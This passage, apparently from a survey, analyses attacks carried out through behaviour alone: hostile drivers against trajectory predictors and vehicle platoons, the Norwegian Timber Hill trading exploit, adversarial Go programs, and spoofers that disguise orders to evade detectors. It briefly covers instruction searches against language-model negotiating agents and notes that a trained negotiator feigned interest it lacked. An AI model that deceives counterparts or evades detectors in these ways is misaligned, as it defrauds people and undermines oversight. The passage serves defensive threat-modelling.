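Other researchers attack the software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the hostile driver follows a path that a real car could drive and that looks normal. In one example, the victim predicts a lane change and brakes to give way, although the other car keeps going straight. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of vehicle dynamics to keep the hostile paths realistic. Its attack increased prediction error by more than 50% on general measures and by more than 37% on measures meant to reflect the effect on planning. In simulation, it could also make the victim leave the road or hit other vehicles. *SA-Attack* (2024) rebuilds its altered paths with a car-following method and smooths their curves so that a real car could drive them.

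When the hostile car stays in its lane, the victim's braking turns out to have been unnecessary, but the wrong prediction behind it is not necessarily a defect. If drivers who drift towards the lane marking change lanes half the time, even the best possible predictor will often be wrong, and slowing down is a reasonable precaution. If the victim leaves the road because of a harmless movement nearby, that is much stronger evidence of a fault.

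### Comparing the victim with a careful driver

A tester can also restrict the attacker less and then check, for each crash, whether a competent driver would have avoided it. The answer depends on how fast that driver reacts. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² when another car cuts in 10 metres ahead at a steady 20 m/s. The gap shrinks by 10 metres for every second the driver takes to react, and by another 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres while the car brakes to 20 m/s. A person who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs a gap of 13.75 metres and hits the other car, while a computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 8.25 metres and avoids the crash. A crash that a human driver could not have avoided can therefore still reveal a defect in an automated driver.

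*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calls a scenario avoidable if, after a reaction delay, the tested car could have stayed on the road and avoided every collision except being struck from behind. Doing so may require knowing what the attacker will do next, which no driver can know, so the paper also tests a fixed braking response that doesn't rely on this knowledge. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) has an expert controller drive through the hostile scenarios and uses only attacks that leave a feasible way out.

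Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, take their standard from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, which describes how a careful and competent driver would respond. They replay each crash with the hostile car on the same path but with a model of that driver controlling the victim's speed. The crash counts against the tested system only if the model avoids it. The table compares their method, CARS, with three other ways of generating crashes.

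| Method | Crashes the careful driver would have avoided | Time during which the hostile car moved implausibly |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

By this standard, only about 7% of STRIVE's crashes are evidence against the tested system. The 88.7% measures how well CARS avoids unfair tests, not how often the tested car crashes or how badly it drives.

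The result also depends on the model of the careful driver. With two other models, the shares for CARS were 79.7% and 97.1%, and all three models avoided the same 73.8% of the crashes. On roundabouts, the main model avoided only 57.5%. It can brake but not steer away from the recorded path, so it may classify a crash as unavoidable when a small swerve would have prevented it.

A more basic limitation of the replay is that the hostile car follows a fixed path, whereas in the original attack it reacted to the victim. If the careful driver brakes early, the replayed car continues along its path, but a real attacker could adjust and try again. The test therefore shows that a careful driver would have avoided this particular crash, but not that the driver could have escaped the attacker.

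Another test generator, *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), reports that about 40% (± 18 percentage points) of the crashes it found in one setup were avoidable, so its crash count would greatly overstate the faults in the tested system. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses simpler rules that assign fault mainly by how the vehicles touched. A car that drives into a vehicle ahead is at fault, a stationary car is not, and contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts against the tested car. These rules are easy to apply, but they would blame a car for hitting a vehicle that cut in and braked, leaving no time to react.

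### The Timber Hill case

Norway's courts had to decide whether an exploit counts as an attack after two day traders independently discovered a flaw in a broker's pricing program. Timber Hill, a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers, used the program to offer to buy and sell shares on the Oslo exchange and earned the difference between the two prices. The judgment by Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) is anonymised, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names the traders as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

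The program moved both its buying and selling prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands. A trader could therefore buy a large block, raise the prices with several tiny purchases and sell everything back to the program. Suppose the program offers to buy at 99 and sell at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each purchase. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, and then four lots of 10 at 102, 103, 104 and 105. These 1,040 shares cost 105,140, and the program now offers 104 for each. If it buys them all at that price, the trader receives 108,160 and makes 3,020. In practice, the program lowered its prices during the sale, which reduced the profit. The traders also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at lower prices.

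Veiby and Larsen needed no access to the program's code. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen said, according to Information Age. The method worked because few other people traded these shares and the whole sequence usually took only minutes. The prosecution charged Veiby with 42 instances and Larsen with 30. These earned Veiby 243,000 kroner and Larsen 156,442 kroner before brokerage fees.

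The program was clearly flawed. Apart from fees, Timber Hill lost what the traders gained from these trades, and a program that adjusted its prices to the size of each trade would have resisted the method. The courts had to decide whether exploiting the flaw was a crime. In October 2010, Oslo's district court gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90, and confiscated part of their gains. An appeal court acquitted both a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two in May 2012.

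All five judges agreed that the traders' conduct fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation, because it gave misleading signals about demand and created artificial prices. But the majority relied on an unwritten principle of Norwegian criminal law that lets a court acquit when a statute's wording covers more than the legislature intended.

Judge Webster, writing for the majority, reached her conclusion with some doubt. She acknowledged that the traders had clearly meant to move the price and had no purpose that would justify it. But expert witnesses regarded the method as accepted practice, the traders had made no false statements, and they were too small to do the market much harm. Timber Hill had also stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which removed an inefficiency from the market. Webster was wary of using criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a program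 whose owner might have accepted some losses because they cost less than better programming.

Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, answered that the traders had created artificial prices purely to profit from them. A human dealer would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the program kept producing false prices for months. If the traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the regulator. He also doubted that harm was limited to Timber Hill, because the head of derivatives trading at another bank had complained repeatedly to the exchange.

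Other facts in the case weaken the majority's argument about harm. The judgment records that on one day in March 2008 the price of one of the shares became so volatile that the exchange halted trading in it. Kjøde (2010) reports in *Robotsaken*, a presentation for Norway's financial regulator, that three brokerage firms accounted for 80% to 90% of the volume in most of the suspicious episodes. Anyone else who traded during those episodes risked getting a price that reflected the traders' method rather than real interest in the shares.

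The claim that the trades were open is also only partly convincing. In AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, Larsen says that "any rational investor" could have done the same openly. Webster accepted that the trades were open, but she also noted in her opinion that it took a trained eye to see through them, partly because other traders could not tell that they all came from one person.

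A month after the judgment, the prosecutor asked in *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012) whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party was a robot. The judgment does not grant that general freedom, because it was based on the facts of the case. The majority gave weight to the traders' small size, which a large firm using the same method could not rely on.

### Laws that look at intent and laws that look at effects

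The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures and other derivatives markets, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Dealers constantly cancel orders as prices change, so a cancellation alone doesn't prove spoofing. The definition depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, so two traders can send identical messages to the exchange and only one of them be spoofing. Larsen and Veiby fall outside this definition because they made their profit by completing real trades.

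The European rule starts with the effect on the market. Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) explains that lawmakers chose this approach because they expected intent to be hard to prove. Norway took the wording of its ban from a 2003 EU directive, which covered orders and trades that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure an artificial price. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2016, kept both tests. Traders can defend themselves by showing they had legitimate reasons and followed a practice the regulator accepts.

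This difference matters for trading programs that learn. An agent may learn to spoof because spoofing is profitable, as Byrd's did in a simulated market. Such an agent may have no intent that a court would recognise, and its owner may not know what it has learned. A test based on effects still covers its orders, but it also covers conduct that almost everyone accepts. The Norwegian judgment gives the example of an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to avoid driving up the price. These orders mislead others about demand, but the court was certain that lawmakers had not meant to punish this.

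### Where to draw the line

Intent is the most natural way to tell an attack from competition. It separates a driver who brakes for a dog from one who brakes to cause a rear-end collision and claim on the other driver's insurance, even though the movement and the damage may be the same. However, legitimate competitors often intend another party's loss too. A penalty taker wants the goalkeeper to fail, and a speculator may hope to profit from a rival's bad forecast. Intent is also hard to apply to a learned agent, as Byrd's example shows.

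Deception can explain why a false order is worse than a shrewd purchase. People can refuse a hard bargain, but they cannot make a sound decision when someone has falsified the facts they need. However, negotiators generally expect some deception. A buyer who understates its budget is bluffing, and so, in a way, was the trained negotiator that feigned interest in items it did not want. Sellers know that buyers bluff and can discount what they say. A seller who ships an empty box, however, has gone beyond any risk the buyer agreed to take. Some attacks also involve no deception, such as when a driver rams another car in plain sight.

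A breach of the rules is the easiest criterion for participants to apply in advance. Poker players know that bluffing is allowed and marking the cards is not. But rules rarely anticipate every exploit, and the hostile car in the study by Song and colleagues caused crashes while obeying all the traffic rules the researchers had given it. A court might still find that deliberately causing a crash breaks a general duty of care, but it would then be deciding the case on the driver's purpose rather than on any particular manoeuvre. A breach also isn't always an attack, since a driver who speeds to overtake an automated car breaks the law but may do the car no harm.

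The best reason to restrict conduct that the victim could have prevented is that it harms third parties. Timber Hill could have fixed its program, but a pension fund that happened to trade at a distorted price could not. On the road, most of the attacks that Song and colleagues found endangered people other than the victim. But this criterion would excuse an attacker who harmed only the intended victim. It would sometimes excuse spoofing too, since some of the other traders in Byrd's simulation did better when the spoofer was active. Ordinary competition also harms third parties, for instance when a large buyer drives up the price for everyone else.

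None of the four criteria is enough on its own, partly because each leaves out what the participants have agreed to risk. Someone who enters a negotiation accepts that the other side may bluff about its limits, and a dealer who posts a price accepts that better-informed traders may take it. Drivers on a public road do not accept that others may try to make them crash. Exploiting a weakness is best called an attack when someone deliberately causes a loss by means that the affected party has not accepted as part of the activity. If a program with no intent of its own causes the loss, whether it counts as an attack depends on whether the program's owner chose those means or kept using the program after learning about them.

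By this standard, the same conduct can be competition with one party and an attack on another. Timber Hill chose to let a program post prices, and losing to people who study those prices is a normal risk of that business. Larsen and Veiby were therefore Timber Hill's competitors, and the majority's reasons for being reluctant to punish them are persuasive. Other investors in the same shares had not accepted the risk that someone might create false prices to profit from a broker's faulty program. For those investors, the minority has the stronger argument, although the case produced little evidence of how much they lost.

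A staged crash is an attack even if the car behind was following too closely. Under the rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the following car would be at fault, perhaps rightly, since a longer gap might have prevented the crash. But its driver accepted the risk that the car ahead might stop for an obstacle, not the risk that someone might stop in order to be hit.

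## Defences when every input is authentic

Calling a staged crash an attack may help the victim in court, but it doesn't protect the car behind. Encryption, signatures and checks against the laws of motion don't protect it either, because the follower's readings are accurate when a driver brakes in order to be hit. These tools are still worth having because they stop attackers from falsifying the readings and so limit them to what they can do by driving, bidding or trading.

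Defences designed for edited inputs don't help much either. Some add random noise to the agent's observations so that small, carefully chosen changes lose their effect. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested one such defence, CAMP, and found that it had no effect on adversarial policies. A car that brakes from 30 to 22 m/s changes the observation far more than such noise does, and the car has actually slowed down. The victim has to respond better to the change, recognise the behaviour behind it, or operate under rules that limit the harm.

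### Training Go programs against their attackers

The simulated runner learned to resist the adversary it trained against, but it still lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues tested whether such training works better in Go, where conditions favour the defender. An opponent has few options, and resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well in a zero-sum game. They wanted a program that makes no losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute cannot reliably beat.

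KataGo's developer had already introduced one defence. From December 2022, the program started 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions containing the ring-shaped groups it misjudged, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues added a second defence by training KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence was the vision transformer described earlier. The table shows how new adversaries did against each.

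| Defence | New adversary | Victim's search (visits) | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack, final adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
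| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training protected KataGo against attacks it had already faced. After training on the hand-written positions, it never lost to the original adversary, and in the arms race it quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But the ring attacks in the table differ only in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and those changes were enough to beat the program again.

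The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives. One of KataGo's inputs marks moves forbidden for this reason, so the program had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

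The defences did make attacks harder. Without them, KataGo lost 82% of games even when it searched a million positions per move. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim, but it almost never won once the victim searched 4,096 positions per move. The final adversary of the arms race remained effective against deeper search, but it needed 26% of its victim's training compute. A defender able to run a long search therefore gets some protection, but not enough to rely on when a single loss is serious.

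Covering more attacks in training would take a lot of computing power, because finding attacks during the arms race took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* reports a related problem in games with many agents, where the protection gained by retraining collapsed against retrained attackers when the density of hostile agents changed.

A newer method might find such weaknesses with less computation. *Search-contempt* (2025) changes how a chess program plays against itself in training. Ordinary search avoids slightly tricky positions, so the network rarely learns from them. The new method steers games towards positions that the network badly misjudges, such as one it rates as better for White when Black is winning, so that the next round of training can correct the error. The paper presents this as a more efficient way to train a strong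 program, not as a defence against a trained adversary. The method also relies on the program's own search to expose mistakes, and even very long searches did not always expose KataGo's.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to exploit it. Attackers would then no longer have a fixed target to practise against, but the victim would lose the safety benefit of frozen weights.

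### A guarantee against an attacker with partial control

Training gives a defender more confidence if a proof shows where it ends up. Liu and colleagues, whose attacker controls a hijacked agent with probability p at each step, offer such a proof. They look for the victim policy that does best against its worst opponent:

maximise over π_ν the minimum over π_α of V(π_ν, (1 − p)π̂_α + pπ_α).

Here V is the victim's expected total reward, π̂_α is the other agent's normal policy, and π_α is whatever the attacker does when it has control. The theorem also covers p = 1, where the attacker has full control.

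Letting both sides learn at the same speed may not find this policy. Suppose a kicker and a goalkeeper practise against each other. The kicker favours the left, the keeper learns to dive left, the kicker switches to the right, and this cycle can repeat. If training stops at the wrong point in the cycle, the kicker will still strongly favour one side. Liu and colleagues let the attacker, here the keeper, learn much faster than the victim. The keeper then exploits any preference almost at once, so the kicker improves only by moving closer to an even mix of left and right.

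Averaged over training, the victim's exploitability provably comes within any chosen margin δ of the lowest possible value. In the practical version of the training method, the victim's learning rate must shrink in proportion to δ⁸ and the attacker's in proportion to δ⁴. Halving δ therefore cuts the victim's rate by a factor of 256 and the attacker's by 16, so training can become very slow.

The main proof covers a victim that stores a separate probability for every action in every state, as a large table would. In a neural network, by contrast, changing the response in one state also changes the responses in others. The number of training steps grows with the number of states, so the guarantee is useless in practice for a game with as many positions as Go. Training must also start from situations varied enough to cover those that matter later, and the defender must know the other agent's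 normal policy and assume a value for p. If any of these assumptions fails, the method may still work, but the theorem no longer applies.

The theorem also guarantees only the best achievable worst case. If a determined driver can make a car crash whatever policy the car follows, the car will still crash under the most robust one.

In a miniature poker game, computing the attacker's best response exactly at every step produced the least exploitable victims, and training against a fast-learning attacker worked almost as well. Liu and colleagues then tried the method on simulated sumo robots, which the proof does not cover because neural networks control them. New attackers trained against the finished victims did worse than those trained against victims from ordinary self-play or from training with equal learning speeds. This is a fairer test than replaying old attacks, although a better attacker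 might still exist.

### What a string-stable car can guarantee

A cruise controller is simple enough for a much stronger guarantee. Take the one-way law again, where u and v are the speeds of the car ahead and of the follower and h is the time gap, and set k₂, the gain on relative speed, to 1/h. This satisfies the condition for string stability. If the car starts at its intended gap of h × v, the term that corrects the gap is zero and stays zero, because the gap and h × v then change at the same rate, u − v. What remains is

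a = (u − v)/h.

The follower's speed is now a weighted average of the front car's recent speeds, with the weights fading over a few multiples of h. Because an average stays within the range of its inputs, the follower never drives faster than the front car's highest speed so far or slower than its lowest, and its gap, h × v, never becomes negative. No pattern of braking and accelerating by the front driver can cause a collision. Each follower is the front car for the next, so the guarantee applies to the whole line.

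The follower also never has to brake harder than the front car. If h is 1 second and the front car brakes from 30 m/s to a stop at 8 m/s², the follower's braking peaks at about 7.8 m/s², which is unpleasant for its passengers.

The guarantee assumes that the car reacts instantly, can brake as hard as the one ahead and starts at its intended gap. A real controller needs extra distance to make up for delays and weaker brakes. A hostile driver who cuts in 10 metres ahead breaks the gap assumption before the controller can respond. The guarantee also covers only collisions, so a driver at the front can still slow everyone behind to walking pace.

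A hostile car inside the line weakens the bound because the cars behind it follow its speed rather than the leader's. If the leader's speed varies by 1 m/s and the attacker magnifies that variation 16.76 times, as in Dunn's example, the speeds of the cars behind can vary by almost 17 m/s, provided the attacker's engine and brakes allow it. Those cars still avoid hitting each other in the idealised one-way case, where each car reacts only to the one ahead. This protection does not extend to two-way platoons, because cars there also react to the vehicle behind and the argument about averaging past speeds no longer applies.

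### Identifying the hostile vehicle

If the vehicles in a platoon can identify a hostile member, they can stop responding to it. Detecting a false message is conceptually simple because another measurement may contradict it. When a car attacks only through the way it drives, accurate measurements will agree with each other, so a detector has to judge whether the car's real movements look like those of a well-behaved one.

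Dadras detects attackers by estimating how each car responds to the car ahead. A central roadside unit collects every car's position and speed, and a program works out the control gains that would explain each car's movements. All honest cars in the model use the same gains, so the program can flag cars whose estimated gains stand out. One version flags cars whose estimates lie more than one standard deviation from the average. The other sorts the cars into two groups and treats the smaller one as the attackers.

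In simulations with 101 vehicles, the grouping version identified every attacker and flagged no honest cars when the measurements were perfect. With a small amount of noise, it found 94.4% of attackers and wrongly flagged 0.69% of honest cars. With the most noise Dadras tried, the figures were 73.6% and 1.55%. Even a 0.69% error rate matters when attackers are rare. If it held for 100 cars, one of them an attacker, about two in five flagged cars would be honest.

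False alarms could be even more common in a platoon with no attackers. A method that always sorts cars into two groups will always produce suspects, and the rule based on one standard deviation would flag about a third of the cars if their estimates followed a bell curve. Dadras's simulated platoons all contained attackers, so the reported error rates don't cover this case. Detection may also come too late, because the best results used two minutes of data and the cars collide after about 27 seconds in one of Dadras's simulated attacks.

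The method can detect an attacker that reports its position and speed truthfully, but only if the attacker has changed its control gains. It excludes the leader and doesn't look for braking that a driver adds to a normal controller. It could also flag a different make of car as an attacker. Because the central unit relies on accurate positions and speeds, a car that falsified its reports might escape detection or shift suspicion to another car.

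Dadras also proposes a way to stabilise the platoon after detection. The method adds a term based on a fractional derivative, which extends differentiation to non-integer orders such as one half. The term makes a wider range of control gains stable. In a simulation of five vehicles with the attacker in the middle, every car crashed without the term and none did with it. About 37 seconds after the attack began, the attacker and the cars behind it had stopped, and the platoon then gradually recovered.

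However, the equations apply the corrective term to the attacker's own acceleration. Dadras assumes a communication link that lets another vehicle send commands to the attacker's controller. An attacker who has reprogrammed its car has no reason to keep that link open, and a defender with such access could instead order the car to brake safely.

*Autonomous Highway Systems Safety and Security* (Sajjad, 2017) takes the more practical approach of changing only the honest cars. Each one measures the distance and relative speed of its neighbours in front and behind. When it detects an attack from one side, it follows the neighbour on the other side. In simulation, this prevented most of the damage, but a few collisions occurred when the detector briefly stopped recognising an attack and was too slow to detect it again. Sajjad also tested the controller on small robots driving in a circle, but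 with perfect detection, so the experiment tested only the response to an identified attacker. Dadras objects that a sudden switch between controllers can itself disturb the platoon.

*AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect a different attacker, a platoon member with valid credentials that lies about its own position, speed or acceleration. The lie may be constant or grow gradually, or the member may falsify all three values together so that they remain physically consistent.

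Their detector is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes in one second of movement data at a time, including each car's speed, acceleration and distance to the car ahead, and classifies whether an attack is under way. Li and colleagues trained it on simulated platoons of six or seven vehicles, some with another vehicle joining or leaving. They labelled a moment as an attack if the cars' movements differed from those in an otherwise identical simulation without the lie, so the detector learns partly from the victims' reactions.

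The paper reports F1 scores of up to 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. (F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.) These scores seem to be averages over attacks and normal driving, and normal driving makes up most of the data. The detailed counts for the general model, with a decision every half second, are less flattering:

- It detected 93% of the moments under attack.
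- It raised a false alarm in 13% of normal moments.
- About a third of all its alarms were false.

At that rate, a car on an ordinary journey would spend about eight seconds of every minute under a false alarm. If the car widened its gap at each alarm, the platoon would lose much of its benefit. A system could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but it would then react later to real attacks.

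Li and colleagues tested the detector only on false reports. A driver who brakes rhythmically and reports it honestly might cause similar reactions in the cars behind, and the detector might flag them. It might equally classify them as a normal response to traffic, which also includes sudden braking.

### Manipulators who disguise their orders

A hostile participant can also learn to look normal. Liu and colleagues trained a sumo adversary that controlled only a fifth of its agent's decisions. Compared with a fully controlled adversary that won equally often, it kept the match much closer to its usual course. An attack can therefore cause serious harm without looking as strange as a blocker lying on the ground. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much partial control can change how often each state occurs, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the limit is informative only if the attacker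 controls about 1% of steps or fewer.

Wang and Wellman's *Market Manipulation* (2020) models a contest between a spoofer and a regulator. The regulator trains a neural network to tell the spoofer's orders from those of an honest market maker. The spoofer then trains another network to disguise its orders as the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. The regulator trains a new detector on the old and new orders, and the cycle repeats. After each round, Wang and Wellman put the rewritten orders back into a simulated market to test whether they still move the price.

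| Strategy | Profit | Effect on price, compared with the original spoofer | Caught by the previous detector | Caught by the next detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades without false orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

Every disguise evaded the existing detector almost completely, and every new detector caught it. Unlike in Go, the attack became weaker with each round. A false order works by making demand look lopsided, which also makes it detectable. To look like a market maker, the spoofer had to make its orders smaller, place them on both sides of the book and accept more unwanted trades. By the second disguise, it earned slightly less than it would have without spoofing. Its remaining effect on price, 22%, was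 also close to the 15% measured for the honest market maker.

These detectors judge traders by their conduct, since every order in the simulated data is authentic. Their task is much easier than a regulator's because they only have to separate one known spoofer from one kind of market maker. A real market contains many other honest traders who cancel orders, and the 100% detection rates don't show how many of them the detector would wrongly flag. Wang and Wellman used simulated orders because there are too few confirmed examples of manipulation to train on. They also acknowledge that a cleverer disguise might preserve more of the manipulation's effect.

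The detector needs data on which orders come from the same trader. A regulator can usually get this data, but a trading program working from an anonymous order book cannot, so this defence depends on the regulator or exchange and may come too late for the victim.

### Changing the rules and the inputs

Some defences work without identifying anyone, but they have drawbacks for everyone. On the road, the simplest is a larger time gap between cars, which makes string stability possible with gentler reactions and leaves more room for delays. At 30 m/s, with cars 4.5 metres long, a lane can carry about 3,130 cars an hour at a gap of one second and 2,180 at a gap of 1.5 seconds. The extra half second reduces the lane's capacity by 30%, and it also reduces the fuel that cars save by driving close together. A system could widen the gap only when it detects a possible attack, but then an attacker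 could cause congestion by triggering the detector.

An exchange can make its data less useful to a spoofer by hiding part of the order book. If it hides the best price and the levels just behind it, where spoofers often place their orders, those orders mislead nobody. A spoofer who cannot see the best price is also more likely to trade by accident. Honest traders lose the same information, and prices may take longer to reflect real changes in demand.

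A trading program can also coarsen its data, for instance by rounding the average price it follows. In the earlier example, 50 extra shares raised the average by a fifth of a cent. A program that rounds to the nearest half cent would ignore that change if the average had started at exactly $10.00. But an attacker can wait until the average is close to a rounding boundary, where a very small order can push it across. Rounding also hides small genuine price movements, which may be all that a short-term trader relies on.

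Cancellation fees can make false orders unprofitable. In the example from Tao and colleagues, a trader who wants two shares saves 0.4 − q on average by placing a false order, where q is the chance that somebody accepts it. If q is 10%, the trader saves 0.3 on average and cancels 90% of the time, so a fee of just over 0.33 per cancelled share would remove the profit. An honest dealer who cancels nine one-share orders for every one that trades would owe about 3 per trade, three times the difference between neighbouring prices in the example. The dealer would have to recover this by offering everyone worse prices.

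Delays can instead reduce the spoofer's speed advantage. Byrd's spoofer could usually move its orders before even the fast traders reacted. A rule that every order must stay in the book for a millisecond would give all of those traders time to react to the false orders. It would also stop an honest dealer from withdrawing an outdated price when news arrives, so dealers would again offer worse prices to protect themselves. An exchange could instead collect orders and match them at fixed intervals, which makes speed less valuable but forces everyone to wait.

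In negotiation, limiting the number of rounds gives the other side less time to build trust or try new stories. This helps shop assistants that gave in more often after a friendly opening. A limit does little for a buyer that raises its offer as the deadline approaches, because a patient seller still gets the highest price in the final round, however few rounds there are. Short limits also prevent some useful deals, because honest parties may need more time to settle several terms.

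A fixed walk-away value protects the buyer better if software outside the model enforces it, since a model may fail to follow written rules like those in the bargaining game. The limit does almost no harm in ordinary use when it is set at the true break-even point, because it then blocks only bad deals. The owner has to know that point in advance, which is easy for a standard part but hard for a used machine whose condition only the seller knows.

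A stricter limit can also secure a share of the gain, but some deals are lost. Suppose the buyer values a machine at 100, sellers' costs are spread evenly between 60 and 100, and every seller holds out for the buyer's limit.

| Buyer's limit | Negotiations that end in a deal | Buyer's average gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 85 | 62.5% | 9.4 |
| 80 | 50% | 10 |
| 70 | 25% | 7.5 |

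A limit of 80 is best for the buyer here, but it rules out deals with half the sellers, even though the buyer and each of those sellers could have agreed on a price that left both better off.

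## How to write a threat model for a multi-agent system

A price limit of 80 was best for the buyer in the last example because every seller knew the limit and held out for it. If the sellers don't know the limit and don't hold out for it, the same limit mostly makes the buyer miss good deals. Any defence depends on assumptions like these about the other side, and a designer writes them down in a threat model.

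Gilmer and colleagues suggest stating what the attacker wants, what it knows, which inputs it can produce, who moves first and whether the game repeats. They also ask researchers to name at least one real system that fits the answers. A system with many participants raises further questions about who can join, how much they can practise and how many may work together. The table gives answers to all of these questions for three typical systems: cars that use radar and radio to follow each other on a public road, a purchasing program that haggles by text, and a program that trades on a public exchange.

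| Question | Vehicle platoon | Negotiating agent | Trading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Any driver; only vehicles with valid credentials can send radio messages | Any seller who can open an account | Anyone with access through a broker |
| What can they do? | Brake, accelerate, change lanes; members also report their own movements | Make offers, write messages, delay, walk away | Place, change and cancel orders; trade |
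| What limits them? | Inertia, brakes, traffic law, danger to themselves | The protocol; reputation, if accounts are hard to replace | Capital, fees, unwanted trades, market-abuse law |
| What do they know about the victim? | The car model and its visible reactions | Its offers and replies, perhaps the language model behind it | An order book that usually hides who placed each order |
| How can they practise? | On a simulator or a car of the same model | In repeated conversations or on a copy of the model | On recordings that do not react, or with real money |
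| What do they want? | A crash, congestion, wasted fuel, a disbanded platoon | A better price, private information, a forbidden refund | Profit, or a rival's loss |
| How many may collude? | A few drivers, or many hijacked cars with one shared flaw | As many accounts as the platform lets one person open | Several accounts under one owner |
| Does the victim adapt? | Only when the manufacturer updates it | Its model stays fixed between versions, but it reacts to the conversation | Its owner can retrain it or switch it off at any time |

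The limits on the attacker need the most care, because they determine what the attacker can make the victim observe. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, derive such limits for malicious phone apps altered so that a classifier labels them harmless. They consider which changes the attacker can make, what the altered app must still do, whether it would look genuine to a human inspector, and whether it would survive automatic processing such as the removal of unused code.

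The same questions apply to attacks carried out through behaviour. A spoofer must choose orders that leave it able to make the real trade it profits from. A driver who stages a crash for the insurance money has to look like an ordinary driver to witnesses, but one who only wants to cause damage doesn't. In a negotiation, the protocol settles many of these questions in advance.

Considering the attacker's goal can also reveal gaps in the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the model may be missing something important if the attacker has an easier way to get what it wants without fooling the victim. Someone who wants to block a motorway can park across it, so a study of subtle braking attacks should explain what the attacker gains from subtlety. The goal also affects what limits the attacker. Fees and unwanted trades deter a spoofer who wants a profit, but a saboteur will accept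 any loss it can afford.

A threat model for a platoon might read: "Up to three hostile drivers in unmodified cars know the other cars' following rule exactly and have had unlimited practice in a simulator. They have 20 minutes to make any two other cars collide. Every radio message is true." Readers can dispute each assumption, and testers can change one and run the test again.

### What practice costs

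The three systems differ most in how easily an attacker can practise. The robot adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained needed 20 million time steps against their victim. If each step took a tenth of a second on the road, the attacker would have to drive in front of the same car non-stop for 23 days. An attacker who needs that much practice has to use a simulator. Attacking a cruise controller takes much less practice, because its formula has only a few constants. Two people could rent a car of the right model, brake in front of it a few times, estimate the constants from its reactions and calculate the attack from them.

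Practising on a copy helps an attacker only if the copy resembles the victim. In the pursuit games of *SUB-PLAY*, attacks often carried over to victims whose view was restricted in a similar way, but they did not reduce how often pursuers with hand-written rules caught their prey. An attacker with the wrong simulator may therefore learn nothing useful from weeks of practice, although a defender should not count on this if anyone can buy the product.

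A negotiating agent is usually the easiest target to practise against, because it talks to anyone and the attacker can walk away without losing anything. Suppose a search like the one by Wang, Politi and colleagues tries 40 sets of instructions and tests each in 10 negotiations. A program could finish these 400 short conversations in a day unless the victim's owner limits how many one counterpart may start. If the attacker knows which language model the victim uses, it can practise privately and avoid that limit.

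On an exchange, the main difficulty is telling a successful trick from luck. Suppose a trick earns μ per attempt on average, and the results vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. For the gain to stand out from chance by two standard errors, the attacker needs about

n = (2σ/μ)²

attempts. With an average gain of $5 and a standard deviation of $100, that is 1,600 attempts. Each one puts money at risk and leaves a record with the exchange, and the market may change before the attacker has finished.

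The Norwegian day traders needed only a few attempts, because little other trading obscured how Timber Hill's program reacted. With a standard deviation of $5 in the formula, four attempts would be enough. Practising on an exchange therefore costs much more against a program that is one of many in a busy market than against one that sets the price almost alone.

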